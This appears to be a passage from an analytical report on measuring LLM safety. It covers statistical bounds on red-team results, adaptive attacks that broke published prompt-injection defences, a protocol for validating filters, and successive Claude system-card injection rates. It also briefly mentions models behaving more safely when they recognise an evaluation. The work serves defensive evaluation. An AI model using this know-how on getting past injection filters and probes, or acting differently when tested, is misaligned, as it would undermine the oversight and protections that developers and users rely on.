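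Readers can make these corrections only if developers publish the counts. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic took five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had led to a response worse than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to such a response. But users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640. Across nine public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one result reported with both an exact number of harmful outcomes and an exact total, and none reported with the correlation. The newest document dates from May 2025, so this finding doesn't cover later system cards.

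### Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn rankings

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, report the Cisco tests behind Help Net Security's article. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need further protection. Four of the 15 models show how much the single-turn and multi-turn rankings differ:

| Model | Single-turn attack success rate | Multi-turn attack success rate |
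|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro does better than Nova 2 Lite in the single-turn test and far worse in the multi-turn test. Both results can be correct because the tests measure different quantities. A firm whose users can hold long conversations with its system should give more weight to the multi-turn result.

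Nova 2 Lite's single-turn and multi-turn rates measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that conversation makes the model safer. The single-turn rate is a share of prompts, which Conley and Chang chose partly because they had worked well as attacks. The multi-turn rate is a share of the attacks made during conversations. Rates also depend on a model's settings. When Cisco's testers turned on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, its multi-turn rate fell from 88% to 43%, so a result for that model means little unless the mode is reported.

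Small differences in the multi-turn ranking are also less certain than they look. The 6,986 attacks came from 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks in 97 conversations per model if the testers spread them evenly. If the attacks were independent, as Cisco assumes in its margins of error, the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 at 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 11.2% would be statistically significant. A correlation of about 0.08 between the outcomes of attacks in the same conversation would make it insignificant. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Nova 2 Lite is far too large for this to matter.

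Conley and Chang propose reviewing any new version whose rate rises by more than 3 points on one of the most effective types of attack. They chose 3 points because the largest margin of error for any model in the single-turn test was 2.11 points. But the difference between two versions includes the error of both. If those errors are independent, its margin is √2 × 2.11, or 2.98 points, just under the threshold. A single type of attack also accounts for only some of the 2,006 prompts, so its margin is wider, and the rule could often flag versions that haven't become worse.

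### What zero failures can show

As defences improve, more tests end without a single successful attack. The observed rate is then 0%, but the true rate may be higher. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent cases, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

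When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. A system that fails 1% of the time would pass such a test about one time in 20.

The bound also applies to false refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that its screening system for genetic design refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, so the upper limit on its false refusal rate is 1.03% if the plans are independent. In a smaller comparison, the system refused none of five legitimate plans, while a leading AI model refused two. With only five plans, the upper limit for the screening system is 45%.

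Kaur shows how quickly the required number of prompts grows as failures become rarer:

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts reveal no failure | Prompts needed to reduce that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A test with the 520 prompts of AdvBench is therefore informative about failures that occur once in 100 prompts and almost useless for those that occur once in 10,000. Kaur also expresses this as a change in belief. Suppose testers want to know whether a system's failure rate is p or half of p. A result with no failures in n prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

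[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

For 520 prompts and a p of 1%, this is about 0.07, so the odds shift roughly 14-fold towards the lower rate. When p is 0.1%, it is 0.77, so the odds barely change.

The strength of evidence that testers should require depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and both failure rates seem equally likely at first, Kaur calculates that the odds must shift 100-fold. That takes 915 prompts without a failure when p is 1%, and 92,097 when p is 0.01%. Kaur takes a hundred thousand prompts as a feasible ceiling, but that many cannot produce even a twofold shift once p falls below about 0.0014%.

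Kaur also draws a more surprising conclusion, that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. For 520 prompts, this is true when p is above about 0.13%. But it is easy to misread, because both results can support the same conclusion. If the choice is between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, one failure in 520 is evidence for the lower rate, because the higher rate predicts about five, and a clean result is only stronger evidence for that lower rate. If the question is whether the system can produce a particular harmful output at all, one reproducible failure shows that it can, while a clean result is little evidence either way.

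### Gaps that more data cannot close

The 3/n bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test cases, so it doesn't limit how often an attacker who searches for the worst input can succeed. Suppose one email in a million contains a phrase that always makes the assistant forward the inbox. A test with 300 emails drawn at random will almost certainly miss it, and so will nine out of ten tests with 100,000 emails. The 300-email test's bound of 1% is still correct, because the assistant fails on fewer than 1% of randomly drawn emails. But an attacker who finds the phrase can put it in every email and succeed every time.

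Kaur makes the same argument in general terms. A system could fail only on a kind of input that almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly all of its real use, so testers can't infer anything about real use from a test with no failures unless they have reason to think the two are similar. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 ordinary requests to chatbots. On a measure of shared wording, the harmful prompts had a similarity score of 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the ordinary requests. This doesn't show that the harmful prompts differ from real attacks, since ordinary users aren't attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check against, and would rather researchers build one than enlarge the existing test sets.

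Testing with more prompts of the same kind also can't show whether a system has learned to avoid harm or only to refuse familiar wording. A model may refuse a harmful request phrased in the present tense but answer the same request phrased in the past tense. Testers can check for this weakness by rewording the same requests and by holding back whole families of attacks from the developers.

Better attackers can provide evidence that a longer list of prompts can't. Kaur imagines an expert team that would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the system is acceptable rise ninefold. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to match this if the unsafe system failed on 0.1% of them and the acceptable one on 0.05%. Another team might have the same 90% attack success rate against unsafe systems but break acceptable ones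 85% of the time. Its failure would raise the odds only 1.5-fold, because it usually breaks both.

The whole campaign counts as one trial here, even if the team sends hundreds of messages, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones. A second trial would need a different team to start again without seeing the first team's results. The percentages are also invented. To estimate the 90% for a real team, testers would have to let it attack a system they already know to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report such a check. Even that estimate would be too high if the system under test recognised the evaluation and behaved more safely than usual. Running more tests that it recognised in the same way wouldn't correct the error.

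## Testing defences with attackers who adapt

Unlike a fixed list of attacks, an expert team like the one Kaur imagines can change its attack when the system blocks it. Suppose the email team trains a filter on its 200 planted emails, and the filter then blocks them all, cutting the attack success rate from 30% to 0%. The filter's developers had seen every email, but whoever wrote the emails had never encountered the filter. A real attacker whose email fails can reword it, see whether the new version gets further, and keep revising. The 0% rate is almost no help in predicting how long such an attacker would take to succeed.

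### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers first learned this lesson from image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. The attacker usually calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error (the gradient), changes the pixels to increase the error, and repeats.

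In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to attackers, which stopped the standard attack. But images that fooled the classifier still existed, and an attacker who knew about the defence could find them by estimating the gradient another way. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. One defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over the random changes reduced the accuracy to zero.

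Adaptive attacks, which testers revise in response to the defence, soon became standard in this field, but they were often too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got around all 13 defences they chose from leading conferences, although their developers had already tried adaptive attacks on nearly all of them. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) suggests that this was too pessimistic. It describes a tool that assembles an attack for each defence from reusable parts. On 10 of 24 defences, the tool found 3% to 50.8% more successful attacks than the best standard tool, and on the rest it did about as well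 or better.

Adversarial training has held up better than most defences when it generates fresh attacks throughout training. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly to large models, doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack, and makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary images.

### Twelve language-model defences, retested

By 2025, researchers were mostly testing their proposed defences for language models with old lists of attacks or generic attack programs. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations retested 12 of these defences with attacks adapted to each one.

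Three of the 12 defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt optimised against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters that try to detect attacks.

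The remaining two defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads the suspect text, and treats failure as a sign of an attack. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary the second time. If the agent takes the same action both times, the untrusted text probably caused it.

The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign had reported 2% attack success on AgentDojo, and Data Sentinel had reported missing almost no attacks.

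For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. All the methods repeatedly propose attacks, score the results, and revise the most promising candidates. In the search method, one language model writes the revisions and another scores the results, with up to 800 queries per case. The attacker receives the system's output and, if there is a filter, the filter's confidence score. The reinforcement-learning method also updates the attacking model according to its scores, using 32 sessions of five attempts per case. A third method, used only on RPO, needs full access to the target model because it uses the model's gradients.

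Reinforcement learning succeeded against RPO 98% of the time and against Circuit Breakers and StruQ every time. With Data Sentinel in place, it made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The search method produced these results on agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
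|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

MELON and PIGuard look perfect against the fixed attack. The medians exclude cases where the search failed, so they slightly understate the effort, especially for PIGuard. MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, and the search succeeded against it in 96% of cases, compared with 100% for the original. The median number of queries rose from 14 to 37, so the training slowed attacks but stopped very few.

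The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini are less one-sided. The fixed attack never worked on this model even without a defence, so any defence would have got a perfect score on the fixed test. The search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Spotlighting therefore seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini at this budget, although Nasr and colleagues write that prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. The researchers expect that more parallel runs would raise the attack's success rate, which is plausible because single runs of the search varied a lot.

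More than 500 people also attacked defended agents in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but didn't know whether they were facing a defence. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search method attacked, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The human result combines everyone's attempts, and up to several hundred people might try a scenario that the search tried once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, the share that succeeded ranged from 0.0% to 2.4%, depending on the model.

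Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which an agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Most of their attacks could not have worked on such a design, though it also suits fewer tasks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but an output check in ordinary application code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This supports David C's preference for ordinary software limits, at least where the software can recognise exactly what it has to block, which is much easier for a known secret than for a misleading summary.

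### PISmith and the cost to useful work

Human testers are expensive, and the search method has to start again on every case. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) train a small attack model once and reuse it. The attack model sees only the target's output. They trained it on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset, then had it write ten planted instructions for each of 1,700 cases from 13 benchmarks in *PIArena* (2026), a test platform by largely the same researchers. Another language model judged whether each response followed the planted instruction.

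Strong defences make this kind of training difficult. When almost every attempt fails, the attack model has little to learn from and tends to repeat the few phrasings that worked. Yin and colleagues therefore reward variety more heavily when successes are rare, and give each success up to five times its normal weight.

The first target was a smaller version of MetaSecAlign. Fixed attacks succeeded against it 4% to 7% of the time, and search methods 11% to 21%. PISmith succeeded on 87% of single attempts and in nearly every case within ten attempts. False alarms by the judge are unlikely to explain PISmith's higher success rate, since the same judge marked few of the fixed attacks as successful.

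PISmith did less well on AgentDojo, where an attack counts only if the agent chooses the right tool and fills in the details correctly. Against GPT-5-nano, 24% of single attempts succeeded, rising to 52% after training on more varied tasks. Some of AgentDojo's tasks were also in the training data, so this wasn't a fully held-out test.

Yin and colleagues also measured how seven defences affected useful work. These are averages over the 13 benchmarks, with the small open model Qwen3-4B as the target:

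| Defence | Score on legitimate tasks | Success of a fixed attack | Success of PISmith, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 85% | 92% |
| Sandwich | 74% | 76% | 91% |
| Instructional | 73% | 83% | 92% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 82% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 89% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 49% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 52% |

They conclude that no defence they tested both preserves useful work and withstands adaptive attacks. The two that resist best, DataFilter and DataSentinel, also reduce useful work the most. But a defence can reduce useful work without stopping most attacks. PromptGuard reduces it by eight points, and 89% of attacks still succeed.

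Results for individual benchmarks show that DataSentinel, like the email assistant that declined links and attachments, is safest where it does almost no useful work. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, it scores 99% on legitimate tasks, and PISmith succeeds 83% of the time. On a test of finding the right passage in a long document, PISmith succeeds only 2% of the time, but the score on legitimate tasks falls from 100% to 8%. DataFilter has the same problem on the long-document test. On SQuAD, however, it cuts PISmith's success from 98% to 67% and lowers the score on legitimate tasks by only one point. It does resist the attack there, though far less than results against the fixed attack would suggest.

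### A protocol for validating a defence

The email team can use these findings to test its new filter, starting by writing down what the attacker knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a randomly chosen key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. The firm's contact list doesn't qualify, because the firm can't change its contacts whenever the list leaks. When the agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time if the attacker didn't know about the defence and 95% of the time if the attacker had full knowledge of it.

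Next, the team plots the attack success rate against the attacker's effort, with and without the filter. It might report the rate after 1, 10, 100 and 800 queries. Effort can also be measured in expert hours and money, as in tests by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. If the filter only shifts the curve to the right, it delays attackers. If the curve flattens at a low level, the filter may be stopping them, or the attack method may be stuck. Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and that restarting it would probably have helped more than continuing. The number of queries also doesn't measure how well an attacker uses them. PISmith and a standard training method each sent 32,000 queries to MetaSecAlign, but the standard method succeeded on only 5% of single attempts.

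The team needs several attack methods, including attacks by people. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each case by the attack that does best on it. Suppose one method breaks the first five of ten cases and another breaks the fourth to the eighth. Each breaks 50% of the cases, but together they break 80%.

The attackers should face the whole system, with the filter, model and sending rule all in place. If the filter misses 10% of attacks and the model follows 10%, the combined success rate would be 1% only if the two kinds of failure were independent, and an adaptive attacker looks for emails that cause both. Testing the parts separately is still useful for finding weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues found that complicated defences often depended on only one or two components.

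The team also runs its legitimate tasks and checks the successful attacks by hand. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which earned a high score without revealing anything about the defence.

Finally, the team keeps some attacks away from the developers. One group of attackers can share its findings while the developers improve the filter, and another group, using different methods, attacks only the finished version. Athalye and colleagues compare this final attack to the test data researchers set aside when training a model. If the developers then change the filter to stop the attacks that worked, they add those attacks to the regression suite, and the new filter needs a new adaptive test. Developers can also include an adaptive attacker in training, as OpenAI does for its browser agent, but they still need different attackers for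 the final test.

### How strong the attacker should be

Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence works, and were not studying how hard it is to break, so their success rates are not estimates of how often real attacks succeed. A developer might object that such tests are unfair, because a stranger who emails the firm doesn't get 800 tries with a confidence score after each one. The stranger may never find out whether the assistant acted on an email, and somebody at the firm would probably notice the first fifty emails. Carlini and colleagues partly agree. They write that defenders have to place reasonable limits on the attacker, and that a test of a spam filter whose model outsiders can't access should differ from a worst-case test of a self-driving car.

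But defenders can't choose their attackers. Large query budgets were also mostly unnecessary, since half of the successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro needed no more than 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. Attackers can also practise in private. If a firm bought its assistant from a supplier, an attacker can buy the same one, test emails on it and send the firm only the one that works. PISmith needed 15,000 training queries, but then usually succeeded on its first attempt, even on kinds of task it hadn't trained on. It faced the same defence in training and in use, so an attacker with a poor copy of the system would probably do worse.

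The right budget depends on what the developer claims. A developer who claims that a filter stops prompt injection should expect testers to use hundreds of queries and full knowledge of the filter. One who claims only that an assistant is safe enough to release can count its rate limits and monitoring as part of the defence, as long as the system enforces them. Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on computing power, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Blocking a sender after 20 suspicious emails is a real limit, but the testers then have to let the attacker open new accounts and practise on a copy of the system.

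## Anthropic: prompt-injection results across successive Claude models

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report of test results, with each new version of its Claude models. Since November 2025, these cards have covered indirect prompt injection on four surfaces, or ways an agent can encounter untrusted content: calling software tools, writing code, operating a computer through its screen and browsing the web. VentureBeat compared the disclosures of four large developers in spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic had published attack success rates for more than one surface.

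The prompt-injection tests changed almost as often as the models did, so the rates in successive system cards don't form one continuous series. Some of the largest changes in the rates occurred while the model stayed the same.

### Who attacked which model

Most of the attacks came from Gray Swan, an outside security firm, but only some of the tests were independent of Anthropic:

| Surface | Tester | Source of the attacks |
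|---|---|---|
| Tool use, to May 2026 | Gray Swan | Contest entries that worked on several older models |
| Tool use, coding and computer use, from July 2026 | Gray Swan | Entries from newer contests, chosen the same way |
| Coding | Gray Swan with Anthropic | Shade, an automated attacker; from May 2026, a version trained on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models |
| Computer use | Gray Swan with Anthropic | Shade, tuned on the 14 cases used in the test |
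| Browser | Anthropic | At first an automated attacker; from May 2026, professional red-teamers who had attacked Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic calls the coding, computer-use and browser tests adaptive, but in the coding test Gray Swan trains Shade on older Claude models and then runs it unchanged on the new one. This favours the new model, because Shade has not been trained on its weaknesses. However, Shade has been trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, which gives it an advantage, since a real attacker rarely knows the target so well.

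### What repeated attempts showed about Opus 4.5

The tool-use test was originally Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. It tests whether attacks can make an agent leak confidential data, pursue a competing goal, produce prohibited content or take a prohibited action. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results from November 2025. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100.

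If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the success rates would be

1 − 0.953^10 ≈ 38% and 1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 99%.

The prediction is slightly too high for 10 attempts and far too high for 100, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others. If, for example, 37% of them never broke and the other 63% broke on 7.5% of attempts, the rates would be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% within 10 and 63% within 100, almost exactly what Gray Swan found.

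Three numbers are not enough to prove that 37% of the cases were unbreakable, because cases that broke once in 10,000 attempts would look much the same. But the calculation shows why the 4.7% average is a poor guide for a developer. In this example, the most vulnerable cases fail on one attempt in 13, and almost all of them fail within 100 attempts.

Shade's results have the same pattern. In July 2026, it succeeded on 15 of its 2,800 attempts (0.54%) to hijack Opus 5 in the computer-use test. All 15 successes came from a single scenario out of 14, where its success rate was 7.5% over 200 attempts.

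### How the tool-use benchmark wore out

The next table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the stated number of attempts. All results from May 2026 onward use extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. IPI is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which replaced ART.

| Card | Version of the test | Model | Success rate | Worse than predecessor? |
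|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | ART, original grading | Opus 4.5 | 63% within 100 | |
| February 2026 | ART, corrected grading, 19 scenarios | Opus 4.5 | 16.5% within 100 | |
| February 2026 | Same | Opus 4.6 | 14.8% within 100; 21.7% with extended thinking | Worse with extended thinking |
| May 2026 | ART, 19 scenarios | Opus 4.7 | 6.0% within 100 | |
| May 2026 | Same | Opus 4.8 | 9.6% within 100 | Worse |
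| July 2026 | IPI, 28 scenarios | Opus 4.8 | 5.5% within 15 | |
| July 2026 | Same | Opus 5 | 2.0% within 15 | |
| September 2026 | IPI, 37 scenarios | Opus 5 | 4.8% within 15 | |
| September 2026 | Same | Fable 5 | 6.5% within 15 | |
| September 2026 | Same | Fable 5.1 | 1.0% within 15 | |

Opus 4.5 appears twice, at 63% and 16.5%. Between the two cards, Anthropic and Gray Swan corrected grading errors, and Anthropic stopped reporting attacks in which the user is the attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 has one chart for indirect injections and another that adds direct injections and jailbreaks, and The Decoder doesn't say which chart its figures come from. The correction may therefore account for all of the fall or only part of it. With the same grading, Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 by less than two points, from 16.5% to 14.8%. Comparing its 14.8% with the earlier 63%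 would wrongly suggest that it stopped three quarters of the attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5. VentureBeat thought Anthropic was right to concentrate on indirect injection but noted that dropping the other results makes comparisons over time harder.

Gray Swan kept the ART scenarios secret from Anthropic, which makes the benchmark a held-out test. Opus 4.6 did worse with extended thinking than without it, whereas earlier Claude models did better. Because of the secrecy, Anthropic couldn't look at the scenarios or the responses to find out why. It saw no such pattern in its other tests and concluded that it had no evidence of a systematic regression.

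By May 2026, ART was close to saturation, the point at which nearly all attacks fail and a test can no longer distinguish between systems. With 19 scenarios, each accounts for 5.3 percentage points, so the difference between 6.0% for Opus 4.7 and 9.6% for Opus 4.8 is less than one scenario. Anthropic also distrusted the benchmark because Gray Swan had designed the scenarios and collected the attacks with older models in mind, and because ART covered only tool use, although agents also encounter injections in code, on screens and on webpages.

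Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 replaced ART with the IPI benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. It has 28 scenarios in which an attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as deleting data or making a payment. The designers chose 1,130 contest attacks that worked on several models. The Claude models ran without their additional safeguards. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor. For a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% and 0.5%. Models from other developers did considerably worse.

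Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8% in six weeks, after Gray Swan enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. Anthropic also stopped reporting models that contestants had attacked directly, since such models tend to do worse on attacks written for them. Fable 5.1's rate was 1.0%, almost four fifths lower than Opus 5's on the same version of the test. Comparing it with Opus 5's earlier 2.0% would make the improvement look too small, whereas the change in ART's grading made the improvement look too large.

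### Linking an old test to a new one

A tester can link the results of two different tests by running at least one old model on both, as Gray Swan did with Opus 5. Statisticians typically do something similar when the basket of goods in a price index changes. They price both baskets in the same month and use the ratio to join the two series.

This works only if the models' relative results stay roughly the same when the test changes, as they seem to on the IPI benchmark. Fable 5's rate was about 1.4 times Opus 5's on both the smaller and larger versions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Fable 5's rate on the smaller version as 2.8%.

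It fails badly for computer use. In November 2025, Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, so Gray Swan built a stronger version. These are the shares of single attempts that succeeded without safeguards:

| Model | Original attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 0% | 28.0% |
| Opus 4.5, standard mode | 0.7% | 35.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 14.2% | 41.8% |
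| Sonnet 4.5, standard mode | 28.4% | 19.0% |

In standard mode, the original attacker succeeded 40 times as often against Sonnet 4.5 as against Opus 4.5, while the stronger attacker succeeded almost twice as often against Opus 4.5 as against Sonnet 4.5. Against Sonnet 4.5, the stronger attacker succeeded less often than the original. Because the two tests rank the models in opposite orders, no conversion factor can translate one test's results into the other's. The 0% for Opus 4.5 meant only that this version of Shade couldn't break it, as the 28% result showed less than three months later.

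### Results by surface

The next table covers coding, computer use and browsing. Each pair of rates gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Shade had 200 attempts per scenario, and the browser attackers had 10. All results use extended thinking except those for the browser safeguards in February 2026. The rates are comparable only between models in the same test.

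| Test | Model | Card | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Worse than predecessor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025, Feb 2026 | 0.3% / 10% | 0.1% / 7.5% | |
| | Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | |
| Coding, retrained attacker | Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 2.34% / 60% | 0.43% / 25% | |
| | Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 7.03% / 57.5% | 2.09% / 37.5% | Worse on three of the four rates |
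| | Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.56% / 32.5% | 0.18% / 10% | |
| Computer use, stronger attacker | Opus 4.5 | Feb 2026 | 28.0% / 78.6% | 17.3% / 64.3% | |
| | Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 17.8% / 78.6% | 9.7% / 57.1% | |
| Computer use, attacker from the Opus 4.7 card | Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 0.46% / 7.1% | 0.61% / 14.3% | |
| | Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 7.14% / 50% | 5.11% / 57.1% | Worse |
| | Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.54% / 7.1% | 0.25% / 7.1% | |
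| Browser, 389 scenarios | Opus 4.5 | Feb 2026 | 6.40% / 18.8% | 0.40% / 1.5% | |
| | Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 0.29% / 2.1% | 0.08% / 0.8% | |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 40.0% / 78.3% | 4.2% / 12.4% | |
| | Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 31.5% / 62.8% | 0.5% / 3.9% | |
| | Opus 5 | July 2026 | 3.70% / 8.5% | 0% / 0% | |

The safeguards are mainly probes, small detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. They usually reduce the share of successful attempts by more than half but are less effective against an attacker who keeps trying. In the computer-use test of Opus 4.8, Shade broke seven of the 14 scenarios without safeguards and eight with them. The extra scenario broke on one attempt in 200, so the difference is probably due to chance, but the results give no sign that the safeguards stopped a persistent attacker.

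Safeguards can also block legitimate work. Anthropic replaced its browser safeguards in February 2026. In the test of Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded in three of 389 scenarios with the new safeguards and in one with the old. But according to Anthropic, the new ones raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use. That looks like a good trade because, unlike the drop in false alarms, the difference of two scenarios could easily be chance.

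### Newer models that did worse

Opus 4.8 was clearly easier to hijack than Opus 4.7 in the computer-use test, where the number of broken scenarios rose from one to seven. The coding result depends on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. Without safeguards, three times as many attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 4.7, but Shade broke 23 of the 40 scenarios instead of 24. Opus 4.8 was therefore more vulnerable to an attacker with one attempt, but about as vulnerable as Opus 4.7 to an attacker with 200.

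For a week before the release, human red-teamers competed for prizes by attacking Claude and rival models in 12 scenarios, without knowing which model they were attacking. Opus 4.8 again ranked between Opus 4.7 and the older Sonnet 4.6 in robustness. The contest's success rates don't show how often real attackers would succeed, because each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model but any number of failed ones.

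With safeguards, the attack success rate in coding rose from 0.43% to 2.09%. Anthropic calls this a slight regression and argues that Opus 4.8 strikes a better balance because it less often mistakes harmless content for an attack. That may be true, but Anthropic doesn't report false-alarm rates alongside the attack rates, so readers can't weigh any reduction in false alarms against the increase in successful attacks.

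The browser test is the exception, with Opus 4.8 doing better than Opus 4.7. That test also favours Opus 4.8 most, because the red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic concedes that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to other models. Shade's coding attacker was not trained on either model, so the coding regression is better evidence than the browser improvement.

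Opus 4.8 has identical unsafeguarded results in the May and July cards, which suggests that the attackers didn't change between them. That makes it possible to compare three of Anthropic's product lines on the same attacks. These are shares of attempts, with extended thinking and without safeguards:

| Product line | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, then Sonnet 5 | 12.71% → 0.31% | 12.0% → 2.25% | 50.7% → 0.93% |
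| Opus 4.7, then 4.8, then 5 | 2.34% → 7.03% → 0.56% | 0.46% → 7.14% → 0.54% | 40.0% → 31.5% → 3.70% |
| Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 | 0% → 0.45% | 0.43% → 0.82% | 5.9% → 29.7% |

Sonnet improved greatly. Opus 5's thirteenfold improvement over Opus 4.8 in computer use only brought it back to the level of Opus 4.7. Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line, got worse on all three surfaces. The declines in coding and computer use were small, but in the browser test the number of broken scenarios rose from 18 to 71 of 129. Developers therefore can't assume that a newer or more capable model will resist injections better, even if it comes from the same company.

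### What the browser results count

Red-teamers made ten attempts to attack Opus 4.8 in each of 129 web environments. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 81 environments (62.8%). With safeguards, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in five environments (3.9%). VentureBeat's statement that attackers hijacked the browser agent 31.5% of the time is correct for a single attempt, but the relevant figure for an attacker who can plant ten different instructions on a site is 62.8%.

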